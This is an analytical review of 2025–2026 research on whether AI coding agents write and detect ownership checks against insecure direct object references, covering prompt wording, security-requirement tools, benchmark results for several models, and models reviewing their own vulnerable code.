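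So an empty folder seems to lower the neutral result somewhat, at least compared with a well-secured project. But the 4.4-point difference is small next to the gains in Vanta's upload handlers, even allowing for the different scoring. Many real projects also contain insecure code, which would push the result the other way.

The effect could be larger when the agent has to read the existing code. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had agents fill in missing parts of real C and C++ projects, and the average difference between secure and insecure surrounding code was 35.4 points. That experiment dealt with memory-safety flaws, so the figure doesn't carry over to ownership checks. But an agent adding a download route has good reason to read the routes beside it, and if they all compare the owner with the session user, it would probably copy the comparison.

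Vanta's researchers name two useful experiments they didn't run. One would place the task in a repository of well-secured code. The other would keep the prompt neutral and put the compliance requirement in a project instructions file.

### How much six handlers can show

Each model wrote one upload handler per prompt, and a second attempt might have come out differently. Two of the six handlers had an open download, and both were in the neutral group. If the SOC 2 sentence had no effect and all six handlers were equally likely to have this flaw, both would still fall in the neutral group one time in five, since 3 of the 15 possible pairs lie there. The researchers therefore report these flaws without giving a rate, and plan three attempts per combination in a follow-up.

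The gains in the overall scores are less likely to be due to chance, because they involve several items at once and recur across tasks. But they are weak evidence about ownership checks, because restricting a download to its owner is one kind of item on a list of 12 and accounts for only a small part of Fable 5's rise from 50% to 92%.

The researchers first checked the code for four dangers: publicly readable storage, weak password storage, credentials written into the source, and personal data in logs. They found none of these in the first 16 outputs, from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. They suspected that the list was too short, extended it, and then found the open downloads and the debug console in the same files. Extending the list was sensible, but it means that they chose what to count after generating the code. A second grader, which scored the outputs without being told which model had written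 them, came close to the researchers' totals on the original items but never assessed the access flaws.

The clean result with the SOC 2 sentence covers only the flaws the researchers thought to look for. Opus 4.8's second handler scored 100%, yet it specified a version of a form-parsing library with a known vulnerability.

Opus 5's better result also calls for some caution. The researchers added that model 20 days later, using a different procedure. Each task ran in a separate session, but the coordinating session had access to the scoring lists, and the researchers can't rule out that some of that information reached the model. They had predicted that Opus 5 would repeat at least one of the earlier flaws in its upload handler, but they report that it repeated none.

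All three models come from Anthropic, so the access result could reflect how one company trains its models. The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues make it unlikely that only Anthropic's models respond to general cues, but neither group reports the effect on ownership checks separately.

Vanta also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that generated code needs checking against SOC 2. Vanta's *The fast, trusted way to earn your SOC 2* advertises software for that standard, and Anthropic describes the company as a customer that uses Claude to write instructions for fixing failed compliance checks. In the study's favour, the researchers published the prompts, scoring lists and all 24 outputs, so others can inspect the download endpoints. They also released an instruction file, generated from a set of SOC 2 controls, for developers to put in their projects. They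 have registered, but not run, a test of whether that file improves code written from a neutral prompt.

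## Rules stated in the prompt and rules left unstated

Vanta's models could tell from the SOC 2 sentence that the data was sensitive, but they had to work out who could download a file. Ong and Vikati (2026) stated the access rule outright in an experiment for Amplifying, a firm that benchmarks the choices coding agents make. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, they asked two agents to build a web application where users create jobs and attach data files to them, and included the sentence "Users should only see their own jobs" in the first prompt.

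The agents passed about 84% of the tests for requirements stated in the prompts and about 41% of the tests for protections the prompts left out. Only one of the named tests concerns access to another user's record. Its score isn't reported separately, but the published figures limit what it could be.

### Six prompts and 33 tests

Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, each built the application three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript framework. Every build followed the same six prompts, which covered, in order, login and the ownership rule; file upload and download; search; administrators; signed messages from an outside service and job sharing; and production settings. Each step added to the code from the previous one, so an early mistake could spoil later tests.

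Scripts then sent requests to the finished application and checked the responses, with no language model as judge.

| Tests | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 for stated requirements | 84.7% | 83.3% |
| Login, sessions and access to another user's job (6 of the 25) | 94.4% | 80.6% |
| Administrator access (also among the 25) | 94.4% | 100% |
| All 8 for unstated protections | 41.7% | 39.6% |

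The agents' results varied widely across the eight unstated protections. All 12 builds blocked path traversal and hid which email addresses had accounts. None limited repeated login attempts or set the security headers the tests looked for, and only three rejected a one-letter password.

None of the eight tests involved another user's records. The 84% and 41% figures therefore cover different protections, and we can't use the drop from one to the other to estimate how often the agents would have checked ownership if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

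Together, the two agents failed 57 tests of unstated protections and 48 tests of things the prompts had asked for. These scores barely support Amplifying's conclusion, in its slides on the study, that the security gaps are "mostly prompt gaps", though some of the 48, such as a cap on search results per page, have little to do with security.

### Access to another user's job

The administrator tests depend only on a user's role, while an IDOR test has one signed-in user request another user's job.

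Ong and Vikati put the IDOR test in the same category as tests of expired tokens, duplicate registrations and password storage. The category has six tests, each run on six builds per agent, so each agent has 36 results. Claude Code passed 94.4% of them, failing two, and Codex passed 80.6%, failing seven.

Few of these can be ownership failures. Ong and Vikati trace the FastAPI failures to the search-result cap and, for Codex, the format of its password hashes. If they are right, all six FastAPI builds passed the IDOR test. That leaves two failures for Claude Code and four for Codex among the Next.js builds, which could be on any of the six tests. Each build took the IDOR test once, so Claude Code passed it in at least four of its six builds and Codex in at least three. Both may have passed every time. The one weak point in this calculation is that Ong and Vikati also write that Codex's hashing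 method passes the password test.

Even these minimums look much better than the results for Toomey's six document portals, where the reviewer found no ownership check on reading in any of them. The models and applications differ, so the added sentence may not explain the whole improvement. But the passes show that the agents could write an ownership check once they had the rule, which rules out a capability gap for those routes. They don't show whether the agents would have inferred the rule on their own, so they can't separate a specification gap from an elicitation gap.

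The prompts also made the task easier by repeating the rule. The download route returns a file "to the job owner", search covers jobs "owned by the authenticated user", and only the owner can share a job. A developer might state the rule once, at the start, and expect the agent to apply it to every route added later, but Ong and Vikati's design doesn't test whether the agent would.

Despite this repetition, the prompts leave some cases open. Administrators can list users and see statistics, but the prompts don't specify whether they may open other people's jobs. The sharing route stores an email address in a list called `shared_with`, but no prompt gives the person at that address access to the job. Read literally, the first prompt's sentence makes sharing useless. The test suite's two users are an administrator and a regular user, so the right answer is clear only when the regular user requests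 the administrator's job.

### Requirements supplied by a tool

Developers can't state a rule they haven't thought of. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Pedro Farinha tried having a tool supply the requirements. The tool is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software. It takes the task's text and a risk level, matches terms in the text to topics in a security manual that Farinha wrote, and returns the requirements it selects. Each requirement is an identifier with a short name, such as "general validation of external input", and contains no code.

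Farinha compared three versions of each task on BaxBench, which tests whether the generated server applications work and also attacks them. The baseline prompt said nothing about security. The curated prompt, which comes with the benchmark, named the weaknesses the attacks would exploit. In the third version, the model received requirements from the tool. In two of the runs, an agent running Opus 4.7 called the tool itself. In the other run, a separate agent selected the relevant requirements and added them to the prompt for a single call to Opus 4.5.

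Each run had 28 tasks and one attempt per task. The table gives the number of working applications with no successful attack, out of all those that worked.

| Run | Baseline | Curated prompt | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, FastAPI | 17 of 26 | 23 of 27 | 18 of 21 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 20 of 22 | 15 of 18 |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 19 |

Farinha emphasises that in the single-call run the share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86%. But the share rose mainly because fewer applications worked, and the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

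A second benchmark, DualGauge, gives better evidence of a security gain. On 59 short Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The share that passed both the security and functional tests rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, which could be chance. Farinha had already used 33 of the 59 tasks while adjusting the instructions, and a language model judged most of the results. Two verdicts cited a requirement's identifier in a code comment as the reason for passing the code.

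Farinha reports no separate result for object-level authorization on either benchmark. The largest gains on DualGauge were in path traversal, log injection and cross-site scripting.

The tool also led Opus 4.5 to add protections that no test checked. In the single-call run, 16 of the 28 programs limited request rates or resource use, and 21 turned off the public API documentation. No baseline program did either. Ong and Vikati's two agents also never limited login attempts, and they left FastAPI's description of the API open to anyone. Farinha only searched the code for these controls and didn't check that they worked. Still, the difference suggests that models often know how to write such protections but leave them out because nobody asks for them.

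Most public servers should limit login attempts, so a general manual can require this. It can also require an access check for each record. But the tool receives only the task description, and if that doesn't say whether employees may read each other's wiki pages, the manual can't provide the rule.

Farinha attributes part of the security gap to "specification" failures, in which the model didn't guess that a property was required. This category includes both specification gaps and elicitation gaps as defined earlier. In one BaxBench task, for example, an attacker could submit a regular expression that takes extremely long to run. None of the 41 requirements from the tool mentioned this, and the application was vulnerable to the attack, as was the baseline version. The application withstood the attack with the curated prompt, which named the weakness. The model could evidently write the defence,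 but this doesn't show whether it should have recognised the danger from the task alone.

### Code that failed for being too strict

In the single-call run, six applications worked with the baseline prompt but not with the tool's requirements. Two had ordinary bugs. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed:

- one refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret;
- one required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`;
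- one rejected a login request that contained an extra field;
- one rejected a request that didn't declare its content type.

The test registers a user with an email address, a password and a name, then sends all three again to log in. The task's specification lists only the email address and password for login, and one of the tool's requirements led the model to reject unknown fields. The server therefore returned an error because of the extra name field, even though the password was correct. This also stopped one of the security tests from finishing, so the benchmark results don't show whether the application was secure.

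DualGauge had similar conflicts. With the tool, 23 tasks newly passed all their security tests, but 17 of them failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of the 17 to code that enforced a requirement the test didn't expect, and only two to faults in the generated code. The rest came from details the task never stated or from problems in running the tests.

Farinha then reran the agent-written BaxBench applications with longer passwords and secrets and with valid card numbers. The tool went from one task behind the baseline to three ahead on FastAPI, and from two behind to level on Flask. He chose these changes after seeing the results, but a test that requires a server to accept the password `pass1` is hard to defend.

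An unexpected ownership check would be harder to justify in an application like the shared wiki, where code that includes one should fail a functional test.

### When a stated rule covers only some users

In December 2025, the security company Tenzai had five coding agents each build a shop, a forum and a file server. According to @IT's *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report on the test, the agents handled basic authorization reasonably well but failed on more complex rules, even when the prompts were clear and detailed.

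In the shop that Codex built, the order endpoint checked ownership only for shoppers, so a seller could open any order in the system. One of Claude Code's deletion endpoints checked ownership for signed-in users but let visitors who hadn't signed in delete orders without any check.

Claude Code's mistake looks like a capability gap. It had an ownership rule and wrote the comparison, but left a way to bypass it, and a sensible shop wouldn't let strangers delete orders. The Codex case is less clear. Sellers presumably need to see orders for their own products, which requires a different condition from the one for shoppers. If the prompt gave a rule only for shoppers, Codex had to guess the rule for sellers.

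In a talk abstract published by AppSec Day Israel (2026), Tenzai describes its prompts as "intentionally security neutral" and focused on functionality, but also as giving clear guidance on authorization. Both could be true if the prompts included the access rules when describing what each role does.

The access policies in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* are easier to interpret because each one stated the condition the model had to translate. The model had trouble with more than ownership. It left out ownership conditions more often than status conditions, but it left out the status condition in 44% of the policies that required one. It also failed to write a correct deny rule for 62.5% of the policies that called for a denial.

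A model can fail under a stated rule even if it is able to apply that rule. The rule may never have reached the model. Farinha's tool returned at least 45,000 characters per request, and in 41 of the 59 DualGauge sessions Claude Code saved the output to a file and read only part of it. The application may also be broken in some other way. All six of Ong and Vikati's Next.js builds failed a basic functional check, so a failed IDOR test there wouldn't necessarily point to a missing ownership check. To show that the model can't apply the rule, an experimenter would have to rule out these causes and see the failure recur over several attempts.

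### One added sentence

As of early October 2026, Datadog Security Labs doesn't seem to have published Toomey's planned experiment on security prompts and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). No other experiment from 2026 seems to have added a sentence such as "users may see only their own documents" to an otherwise unchanged prompt and measured how often the ownership check appears.

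The closest evidence comes from *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security firm IOActive that gave nine models prompts with six levels of security guidance. Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% with no guidance and 61.7% with a bare instruction to write secure code. It scored 59.9% when the prompt named the type of threat and 61.8% when the prompt added examples of secure and insecure code. More specific guidance hardly improved on the bare instruction, though Opus's score varied by six points between identical runs in another of Flood's tests. Flood also found that a security skill raised Codex's score from 78.7% to 83.8%.

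But this guidance described threats and good practice, and automated pattern detectors scored the results. A talk at OWASP Global AppSec USA (2026) compares a one-line instruction file with a full set of security skills on more than 2,500 code samples. It also uses static analysis, which can't detect a missing ownership check without the application's access rule.

The missing experiment would take little work. Toomey published the code of the six portals, so an experimenter could first confirm with two users, A and B, that B can open A's documents in all of them. The experimenter would then make six new builds with the same prompt plus Toomey's suggested owner-only sentence. If B could not open A's documents in any of the new builds, the result would be hard to attribute to luck, because six passes and six failures assigned at random would put every pass in the new group only once in 924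 times.

Running another six builds with a prompt that describes the documents as shared would show whether the agents follow the stated rule or add owner checks whenever a prompt mentions access.

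## How reliably models find missing ownership checks in existing code

Models often write an ownership check once someone states the rule. In existing code, recent models usually miss most IDORs when they have to search a whole application, though in one experiment they caught nearly all of the IDORs when someone pointed them to the vulnerable endpoint. When they do report an IDOR, they are usually right.

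Much of the evidence comes from Semgrep, which sells a code scanner and includes it in its comparisons.

### Fifteen real flaws and 93 false alarms

Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex searched real applications for missing ownership checks. The applications were 11 open-source Python projects totaling more than 800,000 lines of code, according to a summary of the wider study, *Finding Vulnerabilities in Modern Web Apps Using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*.

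The prompt was written as if by a core developer who had heard that the code contained several IDORs and wanted the agent to find them all, explain why each was real, and fix them. This wording assumes that the code has flaws, which probably encouraged false alarms.

| Agent | Real flaws | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 13 | 46 | 22% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 0 | 5 | 0% |
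| Codex, GPT-5-Codex | 2 | 42 | 4.5% |

Semgrep calls the last column the "true positive rate", but it is precision, the share of reported flaws that were real. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real flaws that the agents reported. To calculate it, Semgrep would have needed to know how many IDORs the applications contained. The findings from different runs also overlapped only partially.

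Semgrep's researchers sorted the findings by where the application handled authorization.

| Where the protection was | Claude Code, real findings | GPT-5-Codex, real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 |
| In one function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread across files, or in custom role logic | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 |
| In middleware or framework code that runs automatically | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 |

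(Claude Code's column adds up to 14 real findings, one more than in the first table.)

In a typical false alarm, a handler fetched a project by its identifier with no visible check, but the function it called compared the project's owner with the current user. In another, the handler's class inherited login and administrator checks from its parent class. The agents also flagged public profiles and shared resources, the same mistake as adding an owner condition to the company wiki. The prompt also asked for fixes, so an agent could have broken those features.

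Semgrep concludes that the agents reason well within one file and badly across several. The false alarms support this, but the table doesn't show how often the agents missed real flaws in code with checks spread across files. It also exaggerates the contrast, because the low precision in the last two rows comes partly from how the researchers sorted the findings. If the protection exists in another file, a report that it is missing is almost always wrong.

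Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, did find one subtle flaw in the conference-management application Indico. The code looked up the requested user and stored the result in the variable that had held the caller. It then checked whether the requested user could modify their own account, which was always true, so any logged-in user could read anyone else's account details. Sonnet 4 had to recognize that an existing check was useless, which is harder than noticing that a lookup has no check.

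### High precision, low coverage

In 2026 Semgrep moved to a benchmark with a known set of flaws, so it could also measure the true-positive rate. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) describes 275 possible IDORs in four codebases, 144 of which human reviewers judged real. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) describes the standard prompt, which explains what an IDOR is, what to look for, what to skip and how to investigate.

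These are some of the results from 25 August.

| Model | Precision | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |

Across all 17 configurations without Semgrep's scanner, precision ranged from 68.0% to 88.9%. That is far higher than the 22% that Claude Code reached in 2025, but both the models and the prompt changed, so newer models may not account for all of the improvement.

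The figures also vary between tests. Semgrep measured a true-positive rate of 58.8% for Opus 5 on 14 August and 38.2% eleven days later. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.2 an F1 score (which combines precision and the true-positive rate) of 39% in June, but the model scored 26.8% in August. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) reports that precision fell with the newer models, although it seems to have risen, judging by Semgrep's June and August figures. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. Semgrep also acknowledges that its rule for matching reports to known flaws affected the results enough that it is rerunning the tests. It used a language model to match Mythos's reports and a fixed procedure for the others, so Mythos's rank is especially uncertain.

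The general pattern is more stable than the ranking. In *3.5x more true positives* (2026), Semgrep explains that pattern by arguing that models judge individual endpoints well but fail to look at up to 90% of them. Its product, Semgrep Multimodal, uses static analysis to list the endpoints and gives them to a model one at a time. With Opus 4.8, this raised the true-positive rate from 12.6% to 43.5%, while precision stayed close to 70%. The result favours Semgrep's own product, but other researchers with no scanner to sell found a similar effect with a different tool.

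### Testing whether a finding depends on the missing check

A model could also do well on a benchmark by recognising familiar snippets without understanding who should have access. In its July 2026 audit, *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep tried to determine whether models were doing this. It scanned the hardest of the four codebases, which contained 27 real IDORs, five times with each of five models and five times with Semgrep Multimodal.

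One measure, called counterfactual, involves repairing a flaw that the model reported and scanning the code again. In Semgrep's example, a route returns a file to any verified user. The repair adds the condition `file.user_id == user.id`, after which the model should no longer report the flaw. If it still does, it wasn't responding to the missing check.

Another test, called selectivity, uses safe code that looks flawed. Semgrep's example is a route that deletes a record by its identifier without checking that the user owns it. Only administrators can call the route, so an ordinary user can't exploit it, and the model should not flag it.

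Every model scored 1 on the counterfactual measure and at least 0.99 on selectivity. Semgrep concludes that no model is gaming the benchmark and that all reason soundly about the flaws they report.

The scores show that the reports depend on the code, but they are weaker evidence that the models understood the application's access rule. A model that simply reported every lookup by identifier without an owner comparison beside it would pass the counterfactual test, because the repair adds that comparison. Selectivity would be harder for such a model, but in Semgrep's example the administrator restriction is visible in the first lines of the function. Selectivity also favours models that report little, because they don't flag most safe code either. Each of the five models found only 14% to 16% of the real flaws per scan.

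A harder test would keep the code the same and change the rule, as with the private documents and the shared wiki. Semgrep's examples don't include a test like this.

Semgrep also renamed identifiers in the code to test whether models would still make the same reports. They repeated 78% to 100% of them, depending on the model. In Semgrep's example, though, the call to `get_file_by_id` keeps its name, so a model could still tell that the code fetches a file.

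All five models found the same four flaws, some found another four, and none found the remaining 19. Semgrep Multimodal found only two of those 19.

About half of the missed flaws involved authorization logic spread along the path of a request. Many of the others were as simple as the ones the models caught. The models found every IDOR in the file-download handler but missed the same error in endpoints for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep thinks this is because insecure file downloads appear in every tutorial, and concludes that the models learned the standard pattern rather than general reasoning.

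That may be right, but the models may instead not have opened the other endpoints, or not have read them closely. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to tell the model to check each endpoint.

### Why data-flow analysis misses an absent check

A conventional static analyser can easily list endpoints, but deciding whether one needs an ownership check is much harder because the standard method is to search for dangerous data flows.

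Taint analysis marks values that come from a request, follows them through the program, and raises an alarm if one reaches a dangerous operation without first passing through code that makes it safe. This works well for SQL injection. In every application, text from a user must never change the structure of a database query, so somebody can write the rule once for each language.

In the document application, the number 41 passes from the address to the database in both versions of the query, because the route looks up documents by number. The safe version differs only in the extra condition on `owner_id`, so tracing the number doesn't reveal the flaw. A rule could report every query that lacks such a condition, but it would also report the shared wiki and any handler that checks the owner elsewhere.

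Two analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep's conventional scanner, found none of the 30 flaws in the benchmark by Duarte and colleagues, even though Semgrep's rules produced 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions.

But these tools scored zero out of 30 with their default rules, and static analysis can do better if someone supplies the missing information. According to Yang and colleagues, CodeQL's ready-made query for IDORs covers only C#, while the benchmark's applications use Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. A team that knows how its application checks permissions can write a custom rule for it. Some research tools also infer ownership from the database schema, though these depend on a particular language and way of storing data.

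### Working out what each route must guarantee

Duarte and colleagues' tool, ABSENTIA, uses a language model to infer the access rule from the application itself. One agent first identifies the framework and database, and determines whether the application controls access by ownership, by role or by both. Other agents then find the expressions the application uses to declare routes, read requests and identify callers. ABSENTIA searches the code for those expressions and maps every route it can find, along with its handler, declared checks and database operations.

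A separate agent then examines each route. It reads the handler and the code it calls, and writes down what the route should guarantee, for example that an invoice goes only to the account that owns it. It looks for the code that enforces each guarantee, then tries to describe a request that violates the guarantee but that the server would still accept. If it succeeds, it reports the request, the relevant lines and the likely effect.

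For the benchmark, Duarte and colleagues collected 30 access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications with a median of 220 routes. Half of the flaws fall mainly under CWE-639 and a third under CWE-862. All were publicly disclosed in July 2025 or later, so ABSENTIA's model, the open-weight MiniMax-2.5, is less likely to have seen them in training.

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. In two of those cases, it still reported the flaw after the developers had fixed it, so a stricter count gives 17. Duarte and colleagues also ran the same model with less structure to see which part of the method mattered.

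| Method | Flaws found | Reports per application | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with written guarantees | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Like the models in Semgrep's benchmark, the free agent made few reports, and most of them were correct. It was allowed 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the audit finished. Almost all of the gain in flaws found came from sending the model to every route. Writing down the guarantees helped it find only one more flaw, which is within the variation between runs, but cut the number of reports by a third.

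The precision figures are less certain. No complete list of flaws exists for these applications, so Opus 4.8 judged a sample of the reports. One of the researchers checked part of that sample without seeing the model's verdicts and confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports and 43% of those made without written guarantees. The true precision may therefore be below 51%, and the written guarantees may not improve it.

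In three of the 11 misses, the map didn't include the vulnerable route. In the other eight, an agent read the vulnerable route and tried to work out what it should guarantee, but didn't report the flaw. When Duarte and colleagues gave the same 27 mapped routes to the stronger Sonnet 5, it reported 22 of the flaws. So even when given the vulnerable code, the first model missed 30% of the flaws and Sonnet 5 missed 19%.

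This method also needs an application with enough code to infer its ownership rule, such as a mature invoicing system in which many other routes restrict each invoice to the account that owns it.

GitHub had some success with a similar approach. Its auditing tool first records what each component is for and what its users may normally do, then suggests possible problems and checks each one in a fresh session. The model kept only 38 of its 241 suggestions about access control. It found that people with read-only access to a document could make an editable copy of it, but concluded that this gave them nothing they couldn't get by copying and pasting, which is a sensible judgment about what the access rule is meant to protect.

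People still had to filter the results. GitHub's researchers examined 91 findings of all kinds, rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, and reported 19.

### Choosing the endpoint for the model

Yang and colleagues tested recognition more directly by giving each reviewer a single endpoint and asking about its access-control flaws. They used 69 endpoints with publicly known flaws, each before and after the fix. A good reviewer should flag the first version and accept the second. All reviewers used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, including Claude Code and Codex. The percentages are averages over 35 repositories.

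| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with the whole repository | 97.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude Code, with the whole repository | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| The model alone, with an extract of the code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| Semgrep's rules | 17.1% | 16.2% |

CodeQL flagged neither version of any endpoint it could analyse.

FLINT, Yang and colleagues' own tool, combines a language model with a conventional program. The model lists the records that an endpoint touches and quotes the lines that supposedly protect them. The program then traces where the values in those lines come from, and accepts a check only if it restricts this caller's access to this record. On the token-deletion endpoint, the model quoted the permission call as protection, but the program rejected it because the call never used any value from the stored token.

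The model alone had missed that flaw when it was given only an extract. Both coding agents found it when they had access to the repository, so the earlier miss wasn't an inherent limit of the model. The agents were also better than FLINT overall at telling vulnerable versions from fixed ones, although FLINT was cheaper to run.

The agents' rates are far above those in Semgrep's benchmark. The models and applications differ, but a likely reason is that someone had already chosen the endpoint. The model may also have seen the public flaws in training.

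A tool can flag a vulnerable endpoint without identifying its flaw. Codex flagged 40 of 41 endpoints with flaws that Yang and colleagues had discovered, but it pointed to within five lines of the vulnerable operation in only 23. Claude Code flagged 34 and came that close in 21. FLINT flagged 33 and gave the right reason for 28, though this set of flaws may favor FLINT because Yang and colleagues also developed that tool.

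Yang and colleagues also used FLINT to search for unknown flaws in 57 popular applications. They confirmed 112 flaws with working attacks. The code had no check in only 40 of these, and it checked the wrong object in 41. A reviewer that looks only for missing checks would miss many authorization flaws in mature software.

### A hypothetical application with 100 endpoints

A reviewer that recognises missing ownership checks must be able to tell vulnerable code from sound code. Suppose an application has 100 endpoints. Twenty lack an ownership check they need. The other 80 are sound, either because a check exists somewhere or because everyone may see the data.

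Suppose a reviewer has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 15%. It reports 18 of the 20 vulnerable endpoints (0.90 × 20) and wrongly reports 12 of the 80 sound ones (0.15 × 80). Of its 30 reports, 18 are correct, so its precision is 60%. The table compares it with two other invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Precision |
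|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells most cases apart | 90% | 15% | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Flags nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 19 | 76 | 20% |
| Reports very little | 15% | 1.25% | 3 | 1 | 75% |

The second reviewer finds the most flaws, but it flags sound endpoints at the same rate as vulnerable ones, so its reports don't help identify which endpoints need a check. Testing it only on the 20 vulnerable endpoints would hide this problem, because it flags 19 of them. A program that picked 95 endpoints at random, without reading any code, would also find 19 of the 20 on average. The reviewer's precision of 20% is the same as the share of all endpoints that were vulnerable.

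The third reviewer resembles the models that search freely. Its reports are usually right, but a developer who fixed every problem it reported would still have 17 endpoints with missing ownership checks.

Precision also depends on how common the flaw is. If only two of the 100 endpoints were vulnerable, the first reviewer would report an average of 1.8 real flaws and 14.7 false ones, and its precision would fall to 11% even though its ability hadn't changed. A reviewer tested on an application with many of these flaws can therefore look much better than it would on a well-secured one.

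Comparing vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code avoids much of this problem. In Yang and colleagues' test, Semgrep's rules flagged the two versions at almost the same rate, 17.1% and 16.2%, so an alarm gave almost no indication of whether the flaw was present. Vulnhuntr, a tool that uses a language model, flagged 60% of both versions of the Python endpoints.

FLINT shows how hard it is to limit false positives in practice. On five whole applications, it raised a definite finding on 49% of the 786 handlers. In files with a known flaw, it flagged 80% of the endpoints known to be vulnerable and 52% of the other endpoints. Some of those other endpoints were vulnerable too, so 52% isn't a false-positive rate, but a developer still couldn't treat every report as a bug. Yang and colleagues therefore rank the findings by confidence.

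Sonnet 5's reviews of Toomey's six portals can't supply a false-positive rate either, since none of the six was known to be sound.

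## Models reviewing vulnerable code they wrote themselves

Sonnet 5 reported that documents were openly accessible in two portals it had built, but two cases are too few to show how often models recognise their own mistakes. In two larger experiments, models reviewed their own flawed code and recognised 79% of the flaws in one and about 70% in the other.

Neither figure concerns ownership checks. Most of the flaws were errors in arithmetic or memory handling in C and C++ programs. Such errors are wrong in any program, unlike a missing ownership check, which is wrong only if the records are private. So the experiments can show that models recognise flaws in review that they overlooked while writing, but not how often this happens with ownership checks.

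### Seventy of 89 proven flaws

For *Broken by Default*, Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux, the founders of Cobalt AI, gave five models the same 50 programming requests. A typical request was for a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in an array. With every request, they told the models to write complete, runnable code without commentary, which left the models little room to mention a danger.

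Blain and Noiseux checked the 250 programs with their own analysis tool. It looks for suspicious lines, writes the condition for an error as a formula, and passes the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy it. Any values Z3 finds are an input that should trigger the error.

The C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes. A 32-bit number can't hold that, so the product wraps around to 4, and the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion integers. Writing any integer after the first overwrites other memory. Like an ownership check, the safeguard is a single comparison, which checks n against a limit before the multiplication.

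The tool flagged 162 of the 250 programs, and Z3 found a triggering input for 90 of them. Blain and Noiseux gave each of the 90 back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. One review timed out, which left 89.

| Model | Own flaws recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
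| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |
| All five | 70 of 89 (78.7%) |

Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models know about these flaws but don't apply that knowledge when writing code. In support, they compare the 78.7% with the 55.8% rate at which models generate flawed code.

The 55.8% can't be compared with the self-review results because it comes from a later run with 500 requests and seven models, which replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Haiku 4.5 and added GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. The self-review test used only code from the earlier, smaller run, where the tool flagged 64.8% of programs and Z3 proved a flaw in 36%.

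Even if both came from the same run, the generation rate would be a share of all programs and the recognition rate a share of only the flawed ones. In the smaller run of 250 programs, the models wrote a proven flaw and later recognised it in 70 programs (28%), and wrote one but missed it in 19 (8%).

Some of those 70 could be luck. Suppose a model thinks of the overflow half the time, whether it is writing or reviewing. It would leave the check out of half its programs and then recognise half of the omissions, even though it is no better at reviewing than at writing. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the models write the check when a program needs one. The larger run suggests they rarely do, since 87% of its programs for integer arithmetic and 67% of those for memory allocation had flaws. I therefore think luck is unlikely to explain most of the 70.

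A more serious problem is that Blain and Noiseux report no reviews of sound code. A model that called every program vulnerable would match Mistral Large's perfect score. The tool had found nothing wrong with 88 of the 250 programs, so reviews of those would have been an easy, though imperfect, control. The score also seems to count any program that the model called vulnerable, even if its review cited something other than the proven flaw.

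The 19 misses are uncertain too. Many of the flaws are real, since Blain and Noiseux triggered six of seven selected flaws in running code, four of them memory errors. But the overflow formula assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit machine, 2³² + 4 fits, so a model that accepted the multiplication might have been right if it assumed such a machine.

None of the test's five categories covers authorization. The requests in the authentication category concern password hashing, login tokens and session management, and its only CWE number is for weak password hashing. A model could do well on all of these and still write code that sends user A's document to user B.

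### An instruction to guard against overflow

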